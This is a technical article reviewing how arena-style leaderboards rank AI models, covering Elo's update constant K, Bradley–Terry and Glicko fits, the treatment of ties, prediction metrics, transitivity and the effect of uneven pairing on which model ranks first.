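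Language also changes the result. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, looked for the mix of models with the best guaranteed win rate against any rival. With all Arena votes pooled, the best mix was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. When they split the votes into four language groups and optimized for the group with the worst result, the best mix was Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

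*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) argues that language explains most of the apparent noise in the 140k release. The top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average between the overall ranking and the rankings for language families. Grok 4 fell from third overall to last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic. Rankings by task or by hour differed much less from the overall one.

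This evidence is weaker than it looks because some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, and the researchers scored each group's ranking on the same votes that produced it. Small groups naturally give extreme ratings that closely fit their own data. The researchers also emphasise that roughly two-thirds of decisive votes cancel out, each matched by an opposite vote on the same pair. The same share would cancel out if everyone had identical tastes and the stronger model won two-thirds of the time. Splitting each language's votes by date or prompt would give a fairer test.

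Jung and colleagues found larger differences between tasks, perhaps because they used narrower categories. The correlation between a category's ranking and the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order, was above 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three Claude models were in the top five for data processing, although no Claude model was in the overall top 20. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 decisive votes and lost 30, a record very unlikely to be due to luck.

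In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) found three models that no other model beats on code, mathematics and following instructions all at once, and they did not choose a single winner. Which of the three ranks first depends on how much weight each task gets. An overall leaderboard weights each task by how often its users ask that kind of question.

These differences are one reason a formal test can reject the Bradley–Terry model on arena votes even if no model has changed. Separate ratings for each language or task would help, but each would need its own K. If a group supplies a tenth of the votes, the same random drift over a month occurs across a tenth as many matches, so the best K is about three times as large.

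## What have prediction tests on arena votes found?

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared four ranking methods in *Ranking Unraveled*, the closest arena equivalent of Sonas's search for K. They fitted each method on 75% of 244,978 Chatbot Arena matches among 57 models and predicted the other 25%. The matches were spread unevenly, with 954 for one model and 30,416 for another. They also used a smaller dataset, SLAM, in which 11 models played 2,858 matches and each model had about the same number.

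The four methods were sequential Elo, Glicko, the Bradley–Terry model and a Markov chain. In the Markov chain method, an imaginary walker moves between models. At each step, the walker picks one of the current model's matches at random and usually goes to the winner. Models rank higher the more time the walker spends at them.

| Method | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM | Triples preserved, Arena | Triples preserved, SLAM |
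|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 68.2% | 52.5% |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 | 77.3% | 56.7% |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 0.88 | 51.4% | 51.7% |

On the arena votes, Elo had the highest F1, but Bradley–Terry preserved the most triples. A triple is three models in which A won most of its matches against B, and B won most of its matches against C. A method preserves the triple if it ranks them in the order A, B, C.

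The triples do not test prediction, because the researchers seem to have counted them in the full dataset, including the votes that produced the rankings. The measure also treats a pair that split 51 to 49 the same as one that split 90 to 10. On SLAM, the percentages correspond to 68 of 120 triples for Bradley–Terry and 63 for Elo, a difference of only five.

Daynauth and colleagues tested how much the settings mattered by recalculating F1 with 100 values of K, and did the same for the main settings of Glicko and the Markov chain. Elo's scores varied the most. The best K was below 32, which they describe as the standard value in earlier work, but they do not give the best value itself. They attribute the low value to the complexity of human preferences. A simpler explanation is that the models averaged about 6,400 matches each in the fitting data. With that many matches and fixed strengths,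 the best constant K should be below 2, so we learn little from knowing only that it was below 32.

They calculated these scores on the test matches, with no separate data for choosing K. They do not say whether Elo's 0.90 came from the best of the 100 K values. If it did, the comparison favors Elo, because its score was the highest of 100 attempts and Bradley–Terry was scored only once.

Daynauth and colleagues recommend against using Elo to rank AI models despite its high F1, because its results depend on K and remain unstable even after averaging over shuffled match orders. An appendix to the 2024 version of *Ranking Unraveled* gives the detailed evidence from SLAM, where K = 3 and K = 5 produced different rankings. They recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven numbers of matches, and Bradley–Terry for most others.

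### What the F1 scores measured

Instead of applying F1 to single matches, Daynauth and colleagues compared the number of matches a model should have won with the number it did win. They multiplied the number of matches by the predicted chance of winning and rounded down. If the overlap between the two counts means the smaller one, which is the natural reading of their formula, the score is

F1 = 2 × min(predicted wins, actual wins) / (predicted wins + actual wins)

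If a model were predicted to win 60 matches and won 55, the score would be 0.96. Unexpected wins cancel unexpected losses, as in Sonas's monthly chess totals. Even a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.91 on a model that won 60 of 100 matches.

The F1 score also favours strong models. Suppose A is predicted to win 85 of 100 matches against B, and B the other 15, but A wins 90 and B wins 10. The prediction is off by five wins for each model, yet F1 is 0.97 for A and only 0.80 for B. In the arena results for Elo, the ten highest-ranked models scored between 0.92 and 0.96, and the ten lowest between 0.73 and 0.87.

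Ties could have distorted the comparison between methods. Suppose a model has 42 wins, 28 losses and 30 ties in 100 matches. A Bradley–Terry fit to wins and losses alone gives it a 60% chance of winning. If the researchers used that figure for all 100 matches, they would have predicted 60 wins and got an F1 of 0.82. Elo counts a tie as half a win, so it would predict 57 wins and get an F1 of 0.85. Daynauth and colleagues don't explain how they treated ties in the test, so it's unclear whether this happened.

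Something seems to have gone wrong with the Bradley–Terry predictions. For GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, the F1 was 0.82 with Bradley–Terry and 0.95 with Elo. The researchers blame the imbalance between wins and losses, comparing it to the known difficulty of fitting a logistic regression to rare events, but nearly 4,000 losses are not rare. A Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each model's total score in the fitting data, so its predictions for a random quarter of so many votes should be close too. An F1 of 0.82 would instead mean overestimating wins by about 44%.

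Daynauth and colleagues also do not say whether they chose the held-out matches at random or by date, or how they ordered the two models in each pair. The F1 scores are therefore poor evidence that Elo predicts arena votes better than Bradley–Terry.

### Log loss on 1.5 million votes

Tang and colleagues provide a clearer comparison. They used next-match prediction on their 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes and scored the predictions by log loss:

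| Method | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Glicko | 0.6602 |
| Elo with a shrinking step | 0.6607 |
| TrueSkill | 0.6611 |
| Elo2k | 0.6611 |
| Separate win rate for each pair | 0.6619 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.6931 |

Elo2k gives each model eight numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The pairwise method keeps a separate win rate for each of the 8,256 possible pairs instead of rating each model's overall strength. Each pair starts with five wins in ten imaginary matches.

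All five methods were only slightly better than a coin toss. A perfectly calibrated system would get a log loss of 0.6607 if the favourite's expected score were 0.63 in every match. Elo's log loss was 0.032 lower than that of predicting 50% every time, and the best and worst methods differed by only 0.0017.

With 1.5 million matches, even a gap of 0.0005 between Glicko and Elo is probably not due to luck. The interval of ±0.0008 from the earlier 10,000-match example would shrink to about ±0.00007, and it would include zero only if correlation between votes made it seven times as wide.

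The gap could still come from tuning, since Tang and colleagues chose the settings using the same votes they scored the methods on. They also tuned two constants for Elo's step but tried only three values of a single setting for Glicko and for TrueSkill. A slightly better search could change the order of the methods.

Elo's step shrank as votes accumulated in these tests, so the results do not show which constant K would work well. They do suggest that a large K would make predictions worse. By the noise formula for fixed strengths, K = 32 adds about 0.023 to the log loss. Ties would reduce this somewhat, but Elo would still lose about half of its 0.032 advantage over a coin toss. At K = 4, it would lose less than a tenth. On arena votes, the choice of K could therefore matter much more than the choice between Elo and Glicko.

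### How can F1 be 0.90 when log loss is 0.66?

The two scores measure different things, and the same forecasts can produce both. Suppose A has a true 63% chance of beating B, there are no ties, and a system predicts this correctly. Over 100 matches, its forecasts could be scored in four ways:

| Score | Correct forecast of 63% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on single votes | 63% | 50% |
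| F1 on single votes, models listed at random | about 0.63 | about 0.50 |
| F1 on A's total wins | about 0.97 | about 0.88 |

Log loss is high because nobody can know which 37 votes will be upsets. F1 on win totals is also high, because predicting how many upsets there will be is much easier than predicting which votes they will be. An F1 of 0.90 on win totals therefore doesn't mean that a system predicts 90% of votes correctly. The two studies also used different votes, and the older models in Daynauth and colleagues' data may have been further apart in strength, but that isn't needed to explain the difference in scores.

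### Is one rating per model enough?

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the votes were consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. They randomly split the matches in half and used the first half to calculate extra information about each pair of AI models. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the second half, with and without this information. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the extra information should improve the fit only by chance. They compared their test statistic, twice the improvement in log-likelihood, with the values that chance would produce.

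Their first version of the test used each model's rating from the first half as the extra information, and it did not reject Bradley–Terry on the arena votes. They then tried features that can represent effects specific to a pair, such as one model doing unusually well against another, and rejected Bradley–Terry with p = 0.001. Trying a second test after the first doesn't reject makes a false positive more likely, but doubling the p-value to allow for this gives only 0.002.

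A third version of the test used running Elo ratings, calculated only from earlier matches, and gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ with step sizes of both 0.01 (K = 1.7) and 0.08 (K = 14). Unlike a single fixed strength, running ratings change with recent results, so the rejection could reflect drift in the models or the audience. A run of votes from the same people could have a similar effect.

The departure from Bradley–Terry is real but small. With a step of 0.01, the test statistic was 872. If the test covered all 1.5 million votes, that is an improvement of about 0.0003 in log loss per match. Similarly, Elo2k fitted the arena votes only slightly better than a single rating per model, even when Tang and colleagues chose its numbers with hindsight.

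Opponents in the data also tended to be similar in strength. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the two models' ratings in each match, close to the 0.40 they found for online chess. Chess sites deliberately pair players by rating. On Chatbot Arena, part of the correlation probably arose because models released around the same time were paired most often, and newer models were generally stronger. Close matches are harder to predict, so the log loss would probably have been lower if the platform had paired all 129 models at random.

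### A hint that the update step matters

Tang, Zhang and colleagues used next-match prediction on three arena datasets and found a much larger disadvantage for Elo. Its accuracy was typically 3.6 percentage points lower than that of Glicko-2 (a later version of Glicko), TrueSkill and an online version of Bradley–Terry. These are the results for two of the datasets, one for search systems and one for models that interpret images, counting only votes with a winner:

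| Method | Search, 24,000 votes | Images, 30,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 60.7% | 65.6% |
| Online Bradley–Terry | 64.6% | 69.5% |
| Glicko-2 | 65.3% | 69.6% |
| TrueSkill | 64.7% | 70.0% |

The gap between the first two rows is surprising, because Elo and online Bradley–Terry have the same update rule in different units. In this study, they differed only in step size and in the weight given to ties. Online Bradley–Terry treated a tie as a win followed by a loss, which gave ties twice as much weight as in Elo. This extra weight is unlikely to explain its advantage, because all the systems generally did better when the researchers ignored ties.

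The step size is the more likely cause. Too large a K would often put the weaker model ahead, while too small a K would mainly narrow the gaps between ratings, which matters less for accuracy. Tang, Zhang and colleagues don't report their K or the step size for online Bradley–Terry, and they tuned only the margin for predicting ties. Their result hints that K matters on arena votes but can't show which value is best.

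### Do ties mean that two models are equal?

When Tang, Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the ratings after ties, overall accuracy rose by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for online Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These increases are relative, so a 3% rise from an accuracy of 44% is 1.3 percentage points. The test still included ties among the outcomes to predict. As a control, the researchers skipped the same number of updates at random, which made almost no difference.

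"Drawing Conclusions from Draws" concludes that ties reflect the prompt more than the models. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the least subjective ones. The gap between the models' ratings made little difference except in the most unequal tenth of matches, where ties were 4–11% less common.

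Ignoring ties may also have helped Elo most because it makes the stronger model's lead larger relative to the noise in the ratings. In the earlier example, 30% of votes are ties and the stronger model wins two-thirds of the rest. Counting ties as half a win shrinks that model's lead from 120 points to 83, or by 31%, but reduces the noise by only 16%. The ratio of lead to noise is therefore about a fifth higher when ties are ignored, which would help most if K was too large. Skipping updates at random would not have the same effect, because it changes neither the lead nor the typical noise.

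Statisticians have long had models that give ties their own probability. In one published by Roger Davidson in 1970, each competitor has a positive strength π, and the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions

π_A : π_B : ν√(π_A π_B)

The constant ν sets how common ties are. If equal models tie in 35% of votes, ν is about 1.08. When one model wins 76% of the votes that have a winner, the predicted share of ties falls only to 31.5%, a relative fall of 10%. This is within the range that Tang, Zhang and colleagues observed for the most unequal matches. A weak link between ties and rating gaps is therefore compatible with Davidson's model, in which ties are still evidence that two models are close.

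Chatbot Arena used a simpler rule for ties. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), its Bradley–Terry fit counted every win or loss as two matches with the same result and every tie as one win and one loss, which is equivalent to counting a tie as half a win for each model.

### Adding more settings for ties

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, compared 30 ways of fitting 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes among 129 chatbots. About 20% of the votes were ties. To model ties, they used Davidson's model and an older one by Rao and Kupper, in which voters call a tie when the difference between two answers is below a threshold. Both models originally had one tie setting for all pairs of chatbots, but they let the tendency to tie vary between pairs, using up to 20 extra settings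 for each chatbot.

They measured the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The table shows this error for the votes used in the fit and for held-out data:

| Number of tie settings | Rao–Kupper, fitted | Rao–Kupper, held out | Davidson, fitted | Davidson, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 129 | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
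| 1,290 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 2,580 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

With 1,290 settings, the held-out error was less than half what it was with one setting. Doubling the number to 2,580 improved the fit to the original votes but removed the gain on held-out data, because the settings had been fit to chance patterns in the original votes.

Ameli and colleagues describe the held-out data as a random 10%. They probably set aside whole pairs of models rather than a tenth of each pair's votes, since they describe the 3,455 pairs as their data points. Also, if they had tested on a tenth of every pair's votes, the numbers of ties, and so the errors, should have been much smaller in the test than in the fit. If they held out whole pairs, the test shows how well the ratings predict matches between models that had not met in the fitting data. This is useful, but it doesn't show how well the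 ratings predict later votes.

The best number of settings also depends on how error is measured. Ameli and colleagues calculated a second error that compares predicted and actual proportions, weighting every pair equally. By that measure, Davidson's model did best with 129 tie settings, and the Rao–Kupper model did not improve with 1,290. The extra settings seem to have helped mainly with pairs that had many votes.

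Another extension let the uncertainty of a comparison vary between pairs. Adding it to Bradley–Terry reduced the typical error in the number of wins from 29.7 to 17.4 on the votes used for fitting, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on held-out votes.

Any two of the 30 rankings agreed on the order of at least 98% of pairs of models, and the differences were mostly among lower-ranked models. The extra tie settings changed the predictions more than they changed the order.

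Bakshi and colleagues reached a similar result with far fewer settings. They multiplied the rating gap between related models by a constant. The best multiplier for two versions of the same model was 1.37, which raises a predicted 70% chance of winning to 76%. Related models also tied more often, with ties in 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. This is some evidence against the view that ties depend mainly on the prompt.

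On held-out votes, ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A correction with four to six parameters removed about half of this error and predicted the votes better than models with hundreds of parameters. Most of the gain came from modelling ties, and the leaderboard order barely changed. In a stricter test, Bakshi and colleagues applied the correction to newer data without refitting it, and any improvement in the head-to-head odds was too small to establish.

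### No reported leader for tuned and default settings

None of these studies reports whether tuning the update step, K, changes which model ranks first. Daynauth and colleagues tuned K but did not publish the arena rankings for different values. Tang and colleagues reported prediction losses but not a ranking of the models. The margin that Tang, Zhang and colleagues tuned only determines when a system predicts a tie, so it cannot change the ratings.

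A limited search also found no study from 2025 or 2026 that used earlier arena votes to choose K, a time window or a penalty and then tested the choice on later votes. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) comes closest. It compares several ways of setting K, including a constant 32, and finds that the top models stay consistent. But its Elo tournament uses benchmark scores instead of human votes to decide matches. The model with the better score always wins, whereas the top models on Arena are so close that each wins about half of the votes between them.

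## Does better prediction mean a better order?

A held-out test shows which K predicts matches best, but leaderboard readers mostly look at the order. Simulations by Tang and colleagues give some reason to expect that better predictions bring a better order. With real votes the true win probabilities are unknown, but the researchers set them in their simulations, so they could check whether each method favoured the player more likely to win in every pair.

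They simulated groups of 100 and 1,000 players, drawing both players in each game at random. Each group played 100,000 games, about 2,000 per player in the small group and 200 in the large one. They set the win probabilities in six ways, all of which violate the Bradley–Terry model. In the simplest, the stronger player wins 60% of the time, however far apart the two players are in the ranking.

As the games accumulated, they recorded the log loss of sequential Elo, Elo2k and the pairwise method, along with an ordering error:

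ordering error = (pairs in which the method favours the weaker player) / (all pairs)

The two measures were strongly correlated. When there were few games per player, Elo usually did well on both. With many games, more complex methods such as Elo2k could outperform it on both.

These results compare different methods, each at its best settings, so they don't show that the best-predicting K gives the best order. The ordering error also weights every pair equally. A group of 100 players has 4,950 pairs, so swapping the top two changes the error by only 0.0002. The simulated players were also easier to separate than leading AI models. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 70 points, ten times Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November 2026.

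### Why random pairing helps

The ordering results seem to come from games with random pairing and fixed strengths. Tang and colleagues proved that, under those conditions, a Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited data ranks players by their average win rate, even if the model is wrong.

The proof starts from a property of the best fit, which is that each player's predicted results add up to their actual score. Let q_j be the chance that an opponent is player j, P_ij the true probability that i beats j, and σ the logistic curve. For every player i, the best fit satisfies

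Σ q_j P_ij = Σ q_j σ(θ_i − θ_j)

The left side is player i's average win rate. The right side is the average that the ratings predict, and it rises with θ_i. If everyone faces the same mix of opponents, the right side is the same rising curve for every player, so a higher win rate always means a higher rating. (The sums include an imaginary match against oneself, which counts as half a win on both sides.)

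Some players can appear more often than others without affecting the result, as long as the chance of each pairing is the product of the two players' rates of appearance. Sequential Elo approaches the same ratings if its step size shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate.

### Strong and weak transitivity

Average win rate gives the true order only if the models' results against each other are consistent enough. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines one of the least demanding consistency conditions. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the better model to do at least as well as the worse one against every opponent.

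In both cases below, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C more often than not:

| | Strong | Weak only |
|---|---|---|
| A's win rate against B | 60% | 51% |
| B's win rate against C | 60% | 90% |
| A's win rate against C | 70% | 51% |
| A's average | 65% | 51% |
| B's average | 50% | 69.5% |
| C's average | 35% | 29.5% |

In the strong case, the averages give the right order, as they always do under strong transitivity with random pairing. In the weak case, A narrowly beats both rivals, but B has the best average because it beats C easily. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of matches per pair would put B about 93 points ahead of A, although A wins 51% of their direct matches. A should be first if "best" means the model that beats every other, but B should be first if it means the model most likely to beat a random opponent.

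*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) shows how strong transitivity can fail while weak transitivity still holds. It measures preferences as margins instead of win rates. In its example, A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1, and A leads C by 2. This pattern is then mixed with a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1. Strong transitivity holds while the original pattern has more than twice the cycle's weight, and weak transitivity holds while it has more than half. Below half, C beats A while A still beats B and B still beats C, so no order agrees with every pair. The average margins still rank A first and C last, because the cycle helps each competitor against one rival and hurts it equally against the other. Averages can therefore give the right order when only weak transitivity holds, but weak transitivity doesn't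 guarantee that they will.

Confirming even weak transitivity among closely rated models takes many votes. Toyoda's test assumes that transitivity fails unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. For three models spaced 7 points apart, with win rates of 51%, 51% and 52%, the expected results would reach the test's 5% threshold at about 5,200 votes per pair. The Chatbot Arena data that Tang and colleagues used averaged 181 votes per possible pair.

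### Perfect predictions, wrong order

If pairing is uneven, strong transitivity is not enough either. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, numbered from strongest to weakest. Only four of the ten possible pairs ever meet, each equally often:

- Player 1 beats player 2 in 99% of games.
- Player 2 beats player 4 in 70%.
- Player 4 beats player 5 in 51%.
- Player 3 beats player 5 in 99%.

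With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit can be worked out by hand. If player 5's rating is set to 0, player 4's 51% win rate against player 5 gives it 7 points. Player 2 wins 70% of its games against player 4, which puts it 147 points higher, at 154. Player 3 gets 798 points directly from beating player 5.

| Player | True average against all others | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 952 |
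| 2 | 57.5% | 154 |
| 3 | 50% | 798 |
| 4 | 30.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 13% | 0 |

The fit rates player 3 far above player 2 and implies that player 3 would win 98% of their games, but player 2 would actually win 60%. Player 2 would also win 99% of games against player 5, but those two never play each other, so this doesn't raise player 2's rating.

A held-out test on games from the same four pairs would not reveal the mistake. The pairs form a chain with no loops, so the ratings can match all four win rates exactly. Their log loss on the held-out games is then 0.354, the lowest any forecaster could achieve. Any ratings that put player 2 above player 3 would predict these games worse.

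Error bars would not reveal the effect of the missing pairs either, because they measure only the uncertainty from having a limited number of games. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and resampled them 100 times, following Chatbot Arena's procedure. The middle 90% of player 2's ratings ran from about 125 to 203 points, and player 3's from 726 to 813.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* makes the same point about AI leaderboards. If votes do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, different ways of choosing pairs can produce different rankings, no matter how many votes are collected. The 2026 paper therefore aims to estimate the ratings that would fit best if every pair counted equally.

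In July 2025 Arena announced that it was weighting matches in inverse proportion to how often each pair of models appears, and that it accepted wider confidence intervals as a result. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind its leaderboards, includes this feature. Standard sequential Elo has no such weights. A leaderboard could multiply K by a weight for each match, but a single vote on a rare pair might then change the ratings a lot.

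Reweighting can't supply results for pairs that never met. It would change nothing in the five-player example, because the four observed pairs are already equally common. The 2024 Chatbot Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed covered 3,455 of 8,256 possible pairs.

The example uses extreme win rates, whereas the arena votes that Tang and colleagues tested departed only slightly from Bradley–Terry. Even a slight departure can matter when the leaders are close. Suppose a model does 5 percentage points better against one group of opponents than its rating implies. If that group supplies 40% of its matches instead of 20%, its average score rises by an extra percentage point. In near-even matches, that is worth about 7 rating points, as much as Carbon's lead.

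### What is a 7-point lead worth in log loss?

Even when the pairing is fair, the overall log loss contains little information about first place. A 7-point lead gives Carbon an expected score of p = 0.510 against Gemini 4 Argon. Leaving ties aside, knowing this probability instead of guessing 50% lowers the average log loss of their direct matches by

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ 2(p − 0.5)² ≈ 0.0002

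The direct results are almost as uninformative. If Carbon wins exactly the expected share, a 95% interval excludes an even split only after about 9,500 votes. The actual share is about as likely to fall below the expected share as above it, so a test with 9,500 votes would detect the lead only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 19,300 votes.

Direct matches between the top two are also rare. If a platform pairs 50 active models at random, there are 1,225 possible pairs, so a million votes include only about 800 between any two models.

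Suppose a value of K swaps the two leaders' ratings, so that one is 7 points too low and the other 7 points too high. This raises the log loss by about 0.0008 in their direct matches and by up to 0.0002 in their matches against other models. Averaged over all votes, the increase is at most about 0.00002. Lowering K from 2 to 1 reduces the loss by 0.0007, about 40 times as much, according to the noise formula for fixed strengths. A value of K can therefore have the lowest test loss because it predicts the other 48 models' matches slightly better, even if it ranks the wrong model first.

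The order of the top two models also depends largely on their matches against other models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* describes a search for the most influential votes among 57,477 from Chatbot Arena. Removing two votes changed the leader from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Removing two votes at random would rarely have this effect. The ratings with and without these two votes put different models first but would make almost identical predictions, so a held-out test could hardly distinguish them.

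### Testing only the leading models

One remedy is to score each K only on matches among the leading models, while still using all the votes to update the ratings. The analyst should choose the leaders before the test period and use the same list for every K. Otherwise each K would be tested on the models that rank highest under it.

This greatly reduces the sample. If the platform pairs 50 models at random, matches among the top ten make up 3.7% of the total, or about 37,000 in a million votes. The interval for the difference in loss between two values of K would be roughly five times as wide as with all the votes.

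Matches among the leaders are also the hardest to predict. If the November scores of Arena's top six were their true strengths and each pair met equally often, knowing the exact probabilities would improve on always guessing 50% by only 0.0006 per match. Rating noise worsens predictions by about 0.003 at K = 4 and 0.0007 at K = 1, so at either value sequential Elo would do worse than always guessing 50%, even though that guess doesn't rank the models at all.

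Refitting the prediction scale would solve that problem by pulling the forecasts towards 50%. By the same approximations, K = 1 would then beat the coin toss by about 0.0003 and K = 4 by 0.0001. Detecting the difference between the two would take roughly 27,000 independent matches among the six leaders, or more than two million votes in all if 50 models were paired at random.

A platform could collect those matches faster by pairing the leaders with each other more often. It would then have to correct for the uneven pairing when calculating the overall ranking, and it would have fewer votes left for new models.

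Testing only on matches between the leaders can also change which model looks best. In the weakly transitive example, a test on matches between A and B favours ratings that put A first, because A wins 51% of them, but a test on all three pairs favours ratings that put B first, because B does much better than A against C.

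## How much does first place depend on the update step?

After sequential Elo settles, the gap between two models' ratings keeps fluctuating around the true gap, with a standard deviation of √(173.7 × K) points. If the fluctuations follow a normal curve, the chance that a single pass through the votes ends with the weaker of two models ahead is

P(wrong leader) = Φ(−true lead / √(173.7 × K))

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. At K = 4 the standard deviation is 26 points, so a 7-point lead, like Gemini 4 Carbon's in November 2026, is 0.27 standard deviations. The weaker model then finishes first about 40% of the time.

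| K | Wrong leader when the true lead is 7 points | Wrong leader when the true lead is 50 points | Votes per model that give a batch fit the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 46% | 25% | 43 |
| 16 | 45% | 17% | 87 |
| 4 | 40% | 3% | 347 |
| 1 | 30% | under 0.01% | 1,390 |
| 0.1 | 5% | practically zero | 13,900 |

Cutting the update step, K, from 32 to 4 has a large effect on first place when the lead is 50 points, but very little when it is 7. For a close race, K has to be far below the values used in chess.

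These figures assume that the models' strengths are fixed, the ratings have settled and most matches are near even. Ties help slightly. If a quarter of votes are ties, the 40% at K = 4 falls to 38%. More models close behind the leaders would make the best one less likely to finish first.

A new model would not meet the second assumption at K = 0.1. It would need about 6,950 near-even matches to remove 63% of the error in its starting rating, and Carbon had only 4,255 votes. Shrinking the step as each model gains votes avoids this problem, but the method then behaves much like a batch fit.

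Arena's batch fit is more precise than Elo updates with any constant K in the usual range. If the errors in the two scores are independent, Arena's published ranges for Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon imply a standard error of about 5.7 points in the gap between them. If the true lead were 7 points, a fit this precise would put the wrong model ahead about 11% of the time.

Some leaderboards still use K = 4 on human votes. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which ranks speech models, chose that value to keep ratings stable and limit the effect of noisy judgements. If its leader is ahead by 7 points and loses twice in a row to the runner-up, the two change places. At K = 32, a single loss would be enough, because it would change the gap by 33 points.

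### Experiments with different values of K

In *Elo Uncovered*, an early study of Elo for language models, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested these effects by simulating 1,000 matches between two models that both started at 1400. The better model won 51%, 55% or 60% of the time. A 51% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 7 points. They tried K values of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and compared a single pass with the average of 100 passes through the same results in different orders.

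When the better model won 51% of matches, a single pass often put the wrong model ahead, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging the ratings over 100 match orders made them much steadier, and adding more orders helped little. Boubdir and colleagues describe the ratings as highly stable once the better model wins 60% of matches. But a 60% win rate is a lead of only 70 points, and by the noise formula, a single pass would still end with the wrong leader about 17% of the time at K = 32 and 25% at K = 64.

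They also simulated three models, A, B and C, in which A played only B, and B also played C. In the two cases below, the correct order is A, B, C. The ratings are averages over 100 orders:

| True win rates | K = 1 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B 75%, B beats C 51% | A 1496, C 1361, B 1343 | A 1526, B 1341, C 1333 |
| A beats B 51%, B beats C 75% | B 1454, A 1434, C 1312 | A 1460, B 1453, C 1287 |

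In the second case, raising K from 1 to 16 moved first place from B to A. Boubdir and colleagues correctly conclude that K = 1 was too slow, so the change reflects ratings that had not settled. When K is very small, every expected score stays near 0.5 at first, so the ratings rank the models by wins minus losses. B had many easy wins against C, while A had none. If each pair played 1,000 matches, this approximation puts B about 15 points ahead of A at the end, close to the 20 points in the simulation. After roughly 2,000 matches per pair, A would have passed B even at K = 1.

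The correct result at K = 16 was also fragile. A led B by 7 points, with a standard error of about 3 points on each rating, and a single pass at the same K put B ahead by 41 points.

The human data came from comparisons on 400 prompts, with ties left out. Flan-T5-XXL won 64% of its matches against the smaller Flan-T5-XL and stayed ahead at every K, with or without shuffling. Dolly-v2-7B won only 51% against Dolly-v2-12B. Its lead was volatile in a single pass and stable only with 100 shuffles and a fairly small K.

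A stable order in the Dolly case could still be wrong. If each prompt supplied one judgement, the result was about 204 to 196, which is no real evidence that either model was better. Even with 1,000 matches, if the better model's true win rate is 51%, the weaker model wins more of them about a quarter of the time, and shuffling them cannot correct this.

Boubdir and colleagues recommend at least 100 shuffles, a smaller K for closely matched models and a larger K where one model is clearly better. The two recommendations about K are hard to combine on a leaderboard with both kinds of pairs.

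### What averaging over shuffles removes

Once ratings have settled, averaging over N random match orders reduces the noise from match order about as much as dividing K by N. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for humorous writing, measured this noise across ten orders and found that a model's final rating had a standard deviation of 29.5 points on average and 37.5 at most. The average is about what the formula predicts at K = 10. Averaging over ten orders would reduce the typical standard deviation to about 9 points, which would still reverse a 7-point gap roughly 30% of the time.

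Leaderboards can remove nearly all of this noise with little extra computation by averaging ratings over many match orders. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which compares AI systems for automated research, uses K = 32 but averages over 4,000 orders. If the ratings have settled, this would leave less than one point of order noise in each score.

K can still affect the order after so much averaging if competitors have played too few matches for their ratings to settle. That may be why Daynauth and colleagues found different rankings at K = 3 and K = 5 on their small SLAM dataset. The models in that dataset averaged about 520 matches each, enough to remove 89% of the error in a starting rating at K = 3 and 98% at K = 5.

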